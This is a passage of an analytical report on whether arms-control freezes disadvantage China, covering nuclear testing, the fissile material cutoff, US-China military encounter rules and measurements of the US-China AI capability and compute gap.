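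China qualified as a nuclear-weapon state because it had first tested a weapon in October 1964, but it refused to sign the NPT. It had distrusted such agreements for a decade. According to Gallagher, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on a test ban in 1958, Beijing assumed that they mainly wanted to protect their monopoly from China and France. It had some reason for suspicion, since the Kennedy administration later considered military action to stop the Chinese program. China called the NPT discriminatory. According to Meier and Staack's *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* (2022), it argued that the superpowers saw the treaty as a way to keep China and others from fully developing an arsenal.

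China joined the NPT in 1992. Its nuclear industry wanted American technology, and Washington had made membership a condition for carrying out their 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement. Gallagher thinks these economic benefits would not have been enough without changes in the superpowers' policies. By then the superpowers had agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles and make large cuts in long-range weapons, and the United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea. China had also come to see the spread of nuclear weapons, particularly to India, as a danger to itself.

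In 1995 the NPT's members had to decide how long to extend the treaty. In *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann 2016), Sha, China's ambassador in the test-ban talks, recalled that he had worked for an indefinite extension but arrived in New York to find that his government had decided to support only 25 years. Critics in Beijing objected that an indefinite extension would let the five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons forever.

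Sha says he persuaded his superiors to reverse the decision. He argued that most of the states sponsoring an indefinite extension were developing countries, which China did not want to oppose, and that the sponsors already made up more than half of the 178 members, enough to carry the vote. He also warned that under a fixed term, other states would know they had 25 years to prepare a bomb. Proliferation, he told Heilmann, was "not in anyone's interest – certainly not a nuclear-weapon state's". Sha gave this account 21 years later, credited himself with a large role and misdated China's accession by a year, but his reasoning is that of a government that benefits from the freeze.

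The NPT did not put China at the disadvantage it had predicted. The treaty left China free to build as many warheads as it liked, while Japan and South Korea, both members, may not build any. The charge of discrimination was accurate, but the treaty discriminated against states without nuclear weapons in 1967. India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its nuclear option, and it stayed out.

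China has not always helped preserve the freeze either. Meier and Staack write that it shared weapons-related information with Pakistan, which it regards as a counterweight to India. China's 2025 white paper on arms control still takes credit for breaking the "nuclear monopoly", according to Rust, though China is now one of the five states whose privileged position the NPT protects.

### China's last tests

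The test ban constrained China more directly. When the US Congress ordered a halt to American testing in 1992 and called for a treaty by 1996, China was in the middle of a series of underground tests. It wanted to move from liquid-fueled missiles in silos to solid-fueled mobile ones, which needed smaller warheads with more explosive power for their weight. It was also adding safety features and considering missiles that carry several warheads each.

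China had carried out 45 tests by the time it stopped, or 46 by Gallagher's count. Gallagher counts 1,030 for the United States, 715 for the Soviet Union and Russia, 210 for France and 45 for Britain, which also received American test data. The imbalance was greater than these totals suggest, because a state with few tests has more to learn from the next one. Ten more tests would have increased China's total by 22 percent and the American total by 1 percent.

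In 1982, Beijing said that if the superpowers halved their arsenals and stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, China would stop too and join talks on further cuts. These terms would have reduced the leaders' stocks before freezing anything. In the example above, A would first have cut its force to 500 missiles, and B would have been frozen at a disadvantage of 5 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Gallagher judges that the superpowers had essentially met these terms by 1996.

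China kept testing while it negotiated the test ban. After an explosion on June 8, 1996, it announced that it would hold one more test before September and then stop. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996) described China's tests as the necessary minimum and their number as "extremely limited". China held its last test on July 29 and began a moratorium the next day. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996) declared that the country now had "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force".

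China also gave up some of its demands. It had wanted an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those for large engineering projects, which would have let it keep learning from explosions. It dropped this demand in return for a clause that lets a conference held every ten years reconsider the question. China signed on September 24, the second country to do so after the United States, as its foreign ministry notes in *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

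The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston predicted in 1995 that China would not commit itself to a ban in 1996 if doing so would keep it from developing a more flexible deterrent. Gallagher gives several reasons why China did commit itself. Chinese officials thought that an arsenal that only had to deter nuclear threats and attacks needed no further tests, and developing countries had long wanted a ban. The end of the Cold War also seemed to have made nuclear weapons less important.

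China may have made the treaty stricter than the other nuclear powers wanted. The five powers disagreed about whether to allow very small explosions, and the United States favored a definition of "zero" that permitted yields of up to four pounds. China rejected this definition, according to the Acronym Institute. American experts advised that tests below one kiloton would do little to keep warheads safe, and France drew an international outcry when it resumed testing. President Clinton then chose a complete ban. Under the American definition, the states with the most data and the best instruments would probably have learned the most from tiny explosions, so China had a reason to insist on banning them.

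### What the test ban cost China

A state that cannot test has to maintain its weapons by taking some apart for inspection, experimenting on components and simulating explosions on computers. Scientists need data from past tests to check the simulations. When China signed the test ban, it had less of this data than the United States, fewer experienced designers, less powerful computers, less sophisticated laboratory equipment and less money for inspections. Experts from China's weapons laboratory and armed forces expected the ban to stop or at least slow the development of essentially new warheads.

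China hoped that American help would narrow the gap. *Chinese nuclear threat is real*, a 1999 opinion piece in The Japan Times, cites a New York Times report that Defense Secretary William Perry offered China simulation technology in 1994 in exchange for its signature. Gallagher writes that China wanted joint projects on maintaining warheads without testing, but that opposition in Congress ruled them out.

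The effects still show in China's warheads. Alam and Singh report that fallout from a 1976 test pointed to about seven kilograms of plutonium in the warhead's first stage, compared with an American average of four. Analysts suggest that China still uses relatively large amounts, which makes its warheads more reliable but harder to shrink. The DF-31 missile carries a warhead design from China's last years of testing, and the multiple-warhead version of the DF-5 may carry it too. China would probably need new tests to develop a much lighter design.

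The test ban did not prevent China from fielding solid-fueled mobile missiles or building hundreds of warheads. China had used the two and a half years of negotiations to finish part of its test program, which is one way for a weaker side to limit what it loses from a freeze. The ban left China at a disadvantage in warhead quality, as predicted, but there is little sign that it weakened China's ability to retaliate.

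Whether China would have closed the gap without the treaty is uncertain. The United States had not tested since 1992. If it had continued to hold off while China kept testing, China would have gone on catching up, and the ban took away that chance. But the United States might have resumed testing if China had refused to sign. American laboratories, which had far more experience, could then have developed new designs, and the ban may have protected China from that.

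A freeze in one field can also lose its value when another field changes. In July 1996, the Chinese government asked countries not to deploy missile defenses that undermined strategic stability. After leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States planned much larger defenses. One answer to such defenses is to put several warheads on each missile, which requires the small warheads that China had been developing when it stopped testing. China could still build more missiles, because the test ban does not limit their number.

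### The accusation that China tested in secret

In February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test in June 2020, muffled by an underground cavity, and of preparing others with yields of hundreds of tons. If the accusation is correct, China did not stop testing in 1996.

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, later said that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a seismic event of about magnitude 2.75 near Lop Nur. He called it "a probable explosion" because of how it compared with past explosions and earthquakes, and put the yield at about ten tons, assuming that solid rock surrounded the device. *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026) cites a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that a cavity can weaken the signal of a small test by a factor of 70. A 700-ton explosion muffled this way would look like a ten-ton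 one, so the signal is compatible with the larger yields Washington describes.

It is also compatible with other explanations. The test-ban organization says its network can detect nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more. The organization detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, whereas Yeaw described a single explosion. The events were too weak for it to identify their cause with confidence.

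Ford nevertheless finds the accusation highly credible, because American officials seem to have known about the preparations from unreleased intelligence. He points out that a State Department report drafted before the alleged test raised concerns about Chinese activity at Lop Nur. The report mentioned explosive containment chambers, extensive digging, and frequent interruptions in the data from Chinese monitoring stations. But Ford helped prepare that report, and he has long argued that the United States should carry out very small tests itself.

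Alam and Singh are more skeptical. They note that only the United States and Russia had experience with muffled tests, and that China would have had to dig a large cavity unnoticed, keep it from collapsing and contain the radioactive gases.

China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had "never" engaged in activities that violate the treaty, Newsday reported. Beijing's suspicion that Washington wants a pretext for its own tests has some basis. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, though his energy secretary said this would not include nuclear explosions. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to its Lop Nur test site as the United States allows to its own in Nevada. Such stations might help clear China of false accusations, but they would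 also make small tests harder to hide.

Public evidence does not settle whether China tested. If it did, its leaders presumably thought the freeze disadvantaged them enough to justify a serious risk to their reputation, and they may have recovered part of what they gave up in 1996. If it did not, China has kept to the freeze for thirty years while American officials cite a violation that did not happen as grounds for tests of their own.

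An open return to nuclear testing could help China more than the United States, because China has more left to learn. Alam and Singh report that some Chinese analysts see an American resumption as an opportunity to fill technical gaps with less political damage. Beijing nevertheless urged Washington to reaffirm the testing moratorium in the 2026 *Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian*.

### The fissile material cutoff

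Sha described the test ban and the cutoff to Heilmann as two halves of one plan. The test ban would limit the quality of nuclear weapons and the cutoff would limit their quantity, since every warhead needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In the 1990s, he says, the five nuclear powers agreed to finish the test ban as soon as possible and start on the cutoff immediately. Negotiations on the cutoff have still not begun in earnest.

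The most widely used figures on existing stocks come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) gives estimates for the beginning of 2025, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives the same estimates with margins of error. The last column below divides each plutonium stock by four kilograms, the American average per warhead.

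| | Plutonium in weapons or available for them | End of military production | Warheads this could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.9 tonnes (± 0.6) | 1991 | about 725 |
| United States | 38.4 tonnes | 1988 | about 9,600 |
| Russia | 88 tonnes (± 8) | 2010 | about 22,000 |

These limits are rough, because designs differ and a warhead can use uranium in place of some of the plutonium, but they show how a cutoff would affect each state. The United States and Russia have enough plutonium for several times the warheads they deploy. China has about 620 warheads and enough plutonium for between 575 and 875, allowing for the margin of error. At seven kilograms each, as in the 1976 test, it would have enough for only about 410, so either most of its current warheads use much less or one of the estimates is wrong.

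At four kilograms per warhead, China would need about four tonnes to reach the 1,000 warheads that the Pentagon expects by 2030. Yeaw told the Conference on Disarmament that China might reach parity within four or five years. Even if he meant only the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that the last American-Russian treaty allowed each side, China would need more than six tonnes, twice its estimated stock. A cutoff that entered into force now could therefore stop the Chinese buildup while leaving the American and Russian arsenals untouched. The freeze claim is strongest in this case, where A has stopped building and B has not.

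China also has new ways to produce plutonium. Two reprocessing plants near Jinta in Gansu province appear to be complete, each designed to handle 200 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year. The fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, so one plant at full capacity could separate two tonnes a year, more than two-thirds of China's estimated stock of weapons plutonium. Plants often run far below capacity, and plutonium from ordinary power reactors is less suitable for weapons. China's new fast reactors could make better material, but the first one runs on Russian fuel, which IPFM notes rules out military use of the plutonium it produces. Outsiders cannot easily follow any of this. China last declared its civilian plutonium for the end of 2016, when it listed 40.9 kilograms, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

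China officially supports a cutoff. It called for negotiations in its 2025 white paper, and in 2026 Shen endorsed a non-discriminatory and verifiable treaty but attached conditions. The Conference on Disarmament must first agree on a "comprehensive and balanced" program of work, "all key stakeholders" must take part, and the talks must follow the mandate that the Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon negotiated in 1995. The conference decides by consensus, so any one of its 65 members can prevent these conditions from being met.

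Pakistan has blocked talks on a cutoff treaty for decades, applying China's argument to South Asia. It argues that because India has more fissile material, a treaty that ended production but ignored existing stocks would make Pakistan's inferiority permanent. Meier and Staack report that many observers wonder whether Beijing encourages Pakistan to block the talks so that China can avoid limits on its own weapons, though there is no direct evidence of this. But at the 2022 NPT review conference, China itself successfully resisted calls for a moratorium on production, a simpler measure that could have begun without Pakistan.

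If China objected only to freezing an unequal balance, it could ask for a limit on existing stocks. A ceiling of ten tonnes of weapons plutonium for each state would require the United States to give up 28 tonnes and Russia 78, while China could more than triple its stock. The Shannon mandate allows negotiators to discuss existing stocks, but the conditions Shen listed do not include reducing them. One possible reason is that a limit would require China to declare its stock, which would reveal roughly how many warheads it could build.

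Recent American and Russian decisions make the Chinese worry more reasonable. Both governments had promised to keep part of their surplus plutonium out of weapons permanently. In May 2025 the United States ended its program to dispose of surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry. That October Russia formally left the agreement under which it had set aside 25 tonnes, more than eight times what China is believed to have for weapons. A cutoff would ban new production but would not by itself stop either country from turning such reserves back into warheads.

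The predicted disadvantage has not occurred because there is no treaty. If one had entered into force in the late 1990s, it might have made little difference to China so far. If IPFM is right that China stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1991, all of its recent buildup has drawn on material it already had.

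## Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

The fifth Chinese claim concerns agreements that do not limit weapons or reveal secrets. American ships and aircraft regularly collect intelligence near China's coast, outside its territorial sea and airspace, and Chinese forces go out to meet them. Both governments say they want these encounters to be safe.

Hu Bo, a maritime strategist at Peking University, wrote in Tsinghua CISS's *China-US Maritime Crisis Management* (2023) that Beijing objects to a code of conduct for military encounters because Washington could use it to manage the risks of its own operations around China. From Beijing's perspective, he wrote, such a code would be "like giving seat belts to speeders". He put encounters in China's surrounding waters at more than ten a day and pointed out that most encounters happen there, not near the United States.

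### What the rules tell crews to do

Under the oldest bilateral agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of January 1998, American and Chinese officers meet in most years to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The agreement contains no detailed instructions for crews. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012), a study from the US National Defense University, reports that the Americans wanted the meetings to produce procedures for crews, while China used them to raise broader political and military issues.

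Captains already had to follow the international collision regulations of 1972, which are traffic laws for all vessels on the high seas. Military pilots had no written equivalent for meeting other military aircraft in international airspace, so they relied on customs of safe flying developed over decades.

In April 2014, 21 navies adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) in Qingdao, China. Under the code, warships should keep a safe speed and distance, stay clear of other navies' formations, and not aim guns, missiles or fire-control radars at anyone (Zhou, 2014, *Avoiding Incidents at Sea*). It also gives crews a common set of signals. Two years earlier, China had been the only country to reject the code, according to *Managing unplanned encounters at sea* (Le Mière, 2014). Navies adopt the code on "a voluntary and non-binding basis", according to its text as quoted in Beijing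 Review (2014).

The Chinese and American defense ministries then signed their own rules of behavior for ships and aircraft in November 2014 and added an annex on air-to-air encounters in September 2015. Chinese fighters had intercepted an American P-8 patrol plane in August 2014, and the incident was serious enough to push Washington to seek results before a summit that November, according to The National Interest's *MOUs*.

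Under these rules, crews should communicate actively, keep a safe distance, and avoid reckless maneuvers and anything that looks like an attack. When one aircraft intercepts another, the intercepting pilot should maintain "safe separation" and the other pilot should avoid reckless maneuvers. Macau Daily Times (2015) reported that the annex discourages rude body language.

The rules also have many gaps, which the International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) describes. They set no minimum distance. Ships are supposed to consider visibility, traffic and navigational hazards, and a close pass at high speed may be safe for an experienced pilot but dangerous for a novice. Pilots should follow international procedures only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". Experts on both sides agree that the rules for ships do not apply in territorial seas, but the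 two governments disagree about where China has a territorial sea in the South China Sea. American warships sail through some of the disputed areas to challenge China's claims. During one such operation in September 2018, a Chinese destroyer came within 40 meters of the USS *Decatur* near Gaven Reef, according to Hu's *The Real Risks of Military Encounters Between China and the U.S.* (2022).

Neither CUES nor the bilateral rules cover coast guards. The United States wants to extend them, but Hu (2021), in *Why Are the China-US Military Rules of Encounters Inapplicable to Coast Guards?*, calls this unfair because the US Coast Guard operates globally while China's mainly stays near home. He adds that the weaker a country is, the less willing it will be to "clip its wings" when enforcing its maritime rights. But China is the stronger side in its disputes with Malaysia and Indonesia, where it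 has sent coast guard ships to patrol near oil and gas projects, so rules for coast guards would probably protect those countries' crews more than China's.

None of these agreements settles whether the United States may conduct surveillance near China. The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) made this criticism soon after the two sides finished the air annex. Chinese fighters had intercepted another American surveillance plane in the month the governments signed the annex.

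### Whether the surveillance is legal

Much of the surveillance takes place in China's exclusive economic zone (EEZ). A country's EEZ ordinarily extends 200 nautical miles from its coast and gives it special rights over fish, oil and other marine resources. The country has much broader powers in its territorial sea, which covers only the first 12 miles.

The United States holds that foreign armed forces may sail, fly, conduct surveys and collect intelligence in an EEZ as freely as on the high seas. It has not joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but in the 2014 memorandum it agreed to follow the customary law that the convention reflects. According to Redden and Saunders, all but a few countries regard EEZs as international waters and airspace.

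China, which has joined the convention, reads it differently, arguing that a coastal state's security interests give it a right to limit foreign military activity in its EEZ and that American surveillance threatens those interests. Hu notes that the convention has few provisions on military operations in peacetime, which leaves room for both readings.

China's own practice weakens its case, because Chinese ships have surveyed the seabed and surrounding waters in Japan's EEZ, presumably to support submarine operations. Redden and Saunders observe that China would ideally have permissive rules for its own operations and restrictive ones for foreign forces near its coast.

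The dispute arises partly from Chinese secrecy. American officials justify the flights as a way to reduce uncertainty about a growing military that reveals little about its capabilities and intentions. PLA officers worry that the flights give the United States "battlefield intelligence", and Redden and Saunders list submarines, air defenses and electronic warfare systems among the things China has good reason to hide. A more open China might face somewhat less surveillance, but it would have to reveal some of what the flights are meant to find.

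The legal dispute also explains why China might object to rules even if everyone obeyed them. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that, according to experts, Beijing sees a code of conduct as legitimizing the American operations it wants to stop. A government that agrees on how surveillance planes should behave can seem to accept their presence, which would disadvantage China even if the United States flew no extra missions.

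### How safer flights could mean more flights

The seat-belt comparison also implies that the United States will increase its military activity near China if that activity becomes safer. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States flies 1,000 surveillance missions a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident.

| | Flights a year | Accident risk per flight | Expected accidents a year |
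|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 |
| Rules, and more flights | 1,400 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.07 |
| Rules, and no change in flights | 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05 |
| More dangerous intercepts, and fewer flights | 600 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.12 |

If the rules halve the risk and the United States responds by increasing its flights to 1,400, expected accidents fall from one every ten years to about one every fourteen. Crews on both sides are safer, but surveillance rises by 40 percent, and only the United States gains intelligence from it.

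China would be accepting 400 extra flights in return for 0.03 fewer accidents a year, so it would still benefit overall only if it were willing to accept more than about 13,300 extra flights to avoid one accident. If the number of flights does not change, China gets the additional safety without any extra surveillance.

The last row of the table shows what China might hope to achieve without effective rules. In this example, it accepts slightly more accidents and gets 40 percent fewer flights. Redden and Saunders argue that China deliberately makes encounters risky to discourage American surveillance. They compare this to what the strategist Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which one side uses the possibility of an accident to influence the other. One PLA officer told the Americans at a meeting that his side valued its people's safety but put national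 security first. Effective rules would deprive China of this way to put pressure on the United States.

### Whether the rules increased surveillance

The collision of April 1, 2001 is the best evidence on whether danger keeps American aircraft away. A Chinese fighter hit an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its crew for 11 days. The United States eventually sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the death and for entering Chinese airspace without verbal clearance. It did not apologize for the collision, and neither side insisted on settling who had caused it.

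The MMCA, an agreement to hold consultations, had been in force for three years when the accident happened, but did not prevent it. The accident stopped the flights only briefly. CNN reported in May 2001 that the United States had quietly resumed them (cited in Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*).

The Chinese position depends on the United States being sensitive to risk. The seat-belt argument assumes that Washington will fly more missions if they are safer, and the harassment assumes that it will fly fewer if they are more dangerous. If Washington flies roughly as many missions however dangerous they are, neither safety rules nor dangerous intercepts will change the number much.

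Chinese figures show more American activity after the rules came into force. In April 2021 a Chinese defense spokesperson said that American surveillance aircraft activity around China had risen by more than 40 percent from the same period in 2020, and warship activity by more than 20 percent. The SCSPI, a Beijing think tank that Hu directs, counted nearly 1,000 American reconnaissance flights over the South China Sea in 2020 and 1,200 in 2021.

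These increases are weak evidence that the rules had an effect. They came more than five years after the two governments signed the air annex, and neither count includes the years before the rules. The International Crisis Group attributes the larger American presence to a decision under the Trump administration that the operational risks were small compared with the strategic risks of staying away. A former US assistant secretary of defense told the group, "If we are not operating in their space, we are ceding to their claims". That would have been a reason to fly more even without the rules.

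Counting flights could miss a change in how crews behave. One Chinese expert told the International Crisis Group of a concern that very clear safety commitments would make American operators less restrained. Hu complains about how close some flights come. He writes that a missile-tracking plane flew within 20 nautical miles of the line from which China measures its territorial sea in September 2021, and that a P-8 came within 16 that November, but he gives no earlier distances for comparison.

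The Pentagon's figures on dangerous intercepts also give reason to doubt that the rules made anyone safer. In 2023 Ely Ratner, an assistant secretary of defense, said that Chinese aircraft had carried out more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft since the fall of 2021, more than in the previous decade (Garamone, *U.S. Accuses China of Conducting 'Centralized, Concerted' Campaign of Harassment of Aircraft*). That is about 90 a year, compared with fewer than 18 a year before, so the rate rose at least fivefold while the rules were in force. The figures don't show what happened when the rules took effect, because the earlier decade includes about three years before the 2014 memorandum and seven after it.

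The Pentagon decides which intercepts count as risky, and the International Crisis Group warns that American officials sometimes call Chinese crews unsafe for political reasons. Even so, the number of risky intercepts per flight would have stayed the same only if surveillance had also grown fivefold, and the Chinese counts don't suggest growth anywhere near that large. The illustration above assumed that rules would halve the danger, but the danger seems to have risen, so the record cannot show how the United States would respond to rules that worked.

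Redden and Saunders had predicted this kind of failure. Two years before the 2014 version of CUES and the bilateral rules, they argued that the existing rules at sea, which included an earlier version of CUES, and established practice in the air were already adequate. They argued that incidents happened when China chose not to comply because it wanted to stop the surveillance. The air annex later gave pilots written rules, but risky intercepts still became more common. Ratner attributed much the same motive to China, describing the intercepts as a campaign to "coerce a change in lawful U.S. operational activity".

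The rules may still be useful. Some experts told the International Crisis Group that the agreements helped make encounters more professional over two decades, and the group's 2022 report found no major incident since the 2001 collision. Hu himself says that most encounters are safe. If there are ten encounters a day, 90 risky intercepts a year would be about one encounter in forty.

### The Soviet precedent

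American and Soviet forces had similar encounters during the Cold War, often with worse results. By one account that Redden and Saunders cite, more than 200 American airmen died in incidents between 1945 and 1960. In the 1960s the danger shifted to the sea. In May 1968 Soviet warships collided with an American destroyer, and two weeks later a Soviet bomber crashed while making close passes over an American aircraft carrier.

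In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union prohibited simulated attacks, aerobatics over ships, and dropping objects near them. Ships operating close together had to keep well clear. Ships conducting surveillance had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision and could not embarrass or endanger the ship they were watching. Both governments therefore assumed that surveillance would continue, a point that China has refused to concede.

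Within two years of the agreement, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo. A US Navy instruction of 2008, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea* (2009), says the agreement "greatly reduced friction". During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. The agreement may not have been the only cause, because relations were improving at the time and incidents had already dropped sharply in late 1968 and 1969, before there was any agreement.

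Moscow had turned down earlier American offers to talk, but it accepted in late 1970, after its navy had begun operating far from home. In the 1950s the Soviet navy mostly stayed near its own coast, and the United States had a large advantage in collecting intelligence. By 1970 Soviet ships and aircraft were watching both American coasts and following American fleets around the world. That year the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 vessels. American crews could now harass Soviet surveillance ships, just as Soviet crews harassed American ones. A Soviet interpreter also said privately that admirals worried whether their young captains could handle ships so close to the Americans.

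This history partly supports the Chinese argument. A state that rarely operates near its rival's coast gains less from safety rules, and the Soviet Union showed more interest once it had its own surveillance to protect. But Redden and Saunders think shared fear of escalation was probably the most important reason for the agreement. The two navies also did not need equal strength to reach it, since the United States still had better technology and more carriers.

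If China's position depends on the reach of its navy, that position should now be softening. In 2012 Redden and Saunders thought Chinese interests might change over the next 10 to 15 years, a period that ends in 2027. By one measure, the Chinese navy grew from 110 vessels in 2000 to 360 in 2020. Its ships have patrolled against pirates in the Gulf of Aden and regularly pass between Japan's islands into the Pacific. Hu writes that the American and Japanese militaries follow Chinese forces in their surrounding waters much as China follows theirs. Such voyages give China more reason to want foreign crews to behave predictably.

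Chinese experts told the International Crisis Group that the PLA operates near the United States much less often than American forces operate near China. In the illustration, China would share in the intelligence gain from safer flights only if it flew a comparable number of missions against American forces. It might reach that number around Japan or Guam long before it did off California.

Some Americans have opposed an agreement on the Soviet model because they thought it would benefit China. Pedrozo, who worked on the MMCA for the American side, argued in 2012 that such an agreement would force the US Navy to treat China's as an equal, "something which it clearly is not", and might help China's navy win a larger share of the defense budget. A Lawfare article made a similar complaint about the air annex. It argued that asking the intercepted pilot to avoid reckless maneuvers supports China's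 claim that the slow, four-engined EP-3 turned into the fighter in 2001. These objections from American lawyers suggest that the rules favor the stronger side less than the seat-belt comparison implies.

Hu proposes that the two militaries begin with a code for the high seas, where sovereignty is not at stake, and extend it to the waters near China once they have gained practice and trust. Such a code would apply to both navies on more equal terms. It would also start where accidents are least likely, since most dangerous encounters happen close to China and the two navies have generally cooperated in distant waters.

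### Consultations and hotlines

The dispute over surveillance has disrupted the consultations. In December 2020 a planned MMCA meeting fell through because the two sides could not agree on an agenda, and the American command in the Pacific publicly accused China of not showing up. They met a year later, but by September 2022 the talks were suspended. When Ratner presented the intercept figures in 2023, the American commander in the Pacific said he had been asking to speak with his Chinese counterparts for two and a half years without success.

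The meetings have since resumed. Officers reviewed the rules of behavior in Shanghai in April 2025, according to China Daily's *China, US hold maritime military security talks in Shanghai* (2025). They reviewed them again in Hawaii in late May 2026, two weeks after President Trump's visit to China, according to China Daily's *To show its sincerity for talks, US should rein in its allies* (2026).

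Beijing has been similarly selective about hotlines. Freeman and McFarland list several crises in which Chinese officials delayed or refused American calls, including the 2001 collision and the American shootdown of a Chinese balloon in February 2023. They apply the seat-belt argument here too, saying Chinese leaders think a reliable way to calm a crisis would encourage Washington to take more risks.

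The main exception they describe came in the fall of 2020, when people in Beijing feared an American attack in the South China Sea. Pentagon officials used the defense telephone link to say that no attack was coming, and Chinese officials told them the information was extremely important. China took those calls because it believed it was the one in danger. Whether it feels threatened may also affect how it uses the AI incident channel announced in September 2026.

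## Who is ahead in AI, and in what

All five Chinese claims assume that one side is stronger. Most observers consider the United States stronger in AI, and the evidence supports this for the most capable models and the chips that run them. But China is adding electricity supply much faster, each country leads in some kinds of deployment, and public evidence is not enough to tell which has the better military AI.

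### Frontier models

Researchers usually express the gap between two countries' models as a lag in months. They take a Chinese model's score and look up when an American model first scored as high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with its Capabilities Index, an overall measure of what models can do. By that measure, every model since 2023 that was the most capable in the world when it came out has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

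Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a shorter lag of four months, which two Epoch researchers calculated in May 2026. It measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. The best open models have lately been Chinese, but the figure is not a direct measure of how far China trails the United States, because Google, OpenAI and Nvidia release open models too, and a Chinese company that kept its best model closed would drop out of the comparison. The figure also covers only the period since January 2026.

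Four months may make the gap sound smaller than it was. Epoch AI put the average difference at 8 index points and measures the frontier's pace since September 2024 as 14 points a year. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. Both the four-month and seven-month figures can be right if the closed models had just made an unusually large jump.

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested Chinese models directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only hacking skills. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released that June, and V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The tests were 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.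 AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers software engineering, science and mathematics.

| Test | Chinese model | Closest earlier American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
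| AISI, simulated network attack | V4-Pro | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, all fields | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

In a separate test on nine benchmarks, CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading American models.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking skills for open models released between January and September 2025, so that gap has narrowed. But in April 2026 two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, and found it well below the latest frontier models at hacking.

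A lag in months also does not show how large the present gap is. On a CAISI benchmark that measures how far a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. They scored 98.6 and 99.5 percent on a set of high-school mathematics problems, but that test is little use for comparing them because both solved nearly all of it.

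Reports from October 2026 differ sharply on how far China trails the United States in AI, partly because they use different tests. Bloomberg Intelligence put the lag at 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). It used the LiveBench ranking, where DeepSeek's best model had 81.1 points and Anthropic's had 83.4. In Artificial Analysis's ranking, the best Chinese model had 47 points and the best American one 65, a gap of 28 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports those scores, along with an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. The article suggests the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and find it harder to train their models on the outputs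 of American ones (distillation).

### Chips and compute

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, put expected chip output for 2026 at 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. The B300 is a top chip from the American company Nvidia, used here as a common unit for comparing chips of different power.

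Both figures come from IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It appeared in October 2025, so these were forecasts, and Feith was using them eight months later. IFP worked out the American figure in three steps:

1. From Nvidia's revenue and prices, it estimated that the world's stock of Nvidia AI chips would reach 3.34 million B300-equivalents by the end of 2025.
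2. It assumed that this stock would grow 2.3 times in 2026, which meant 4.34 million new ones.
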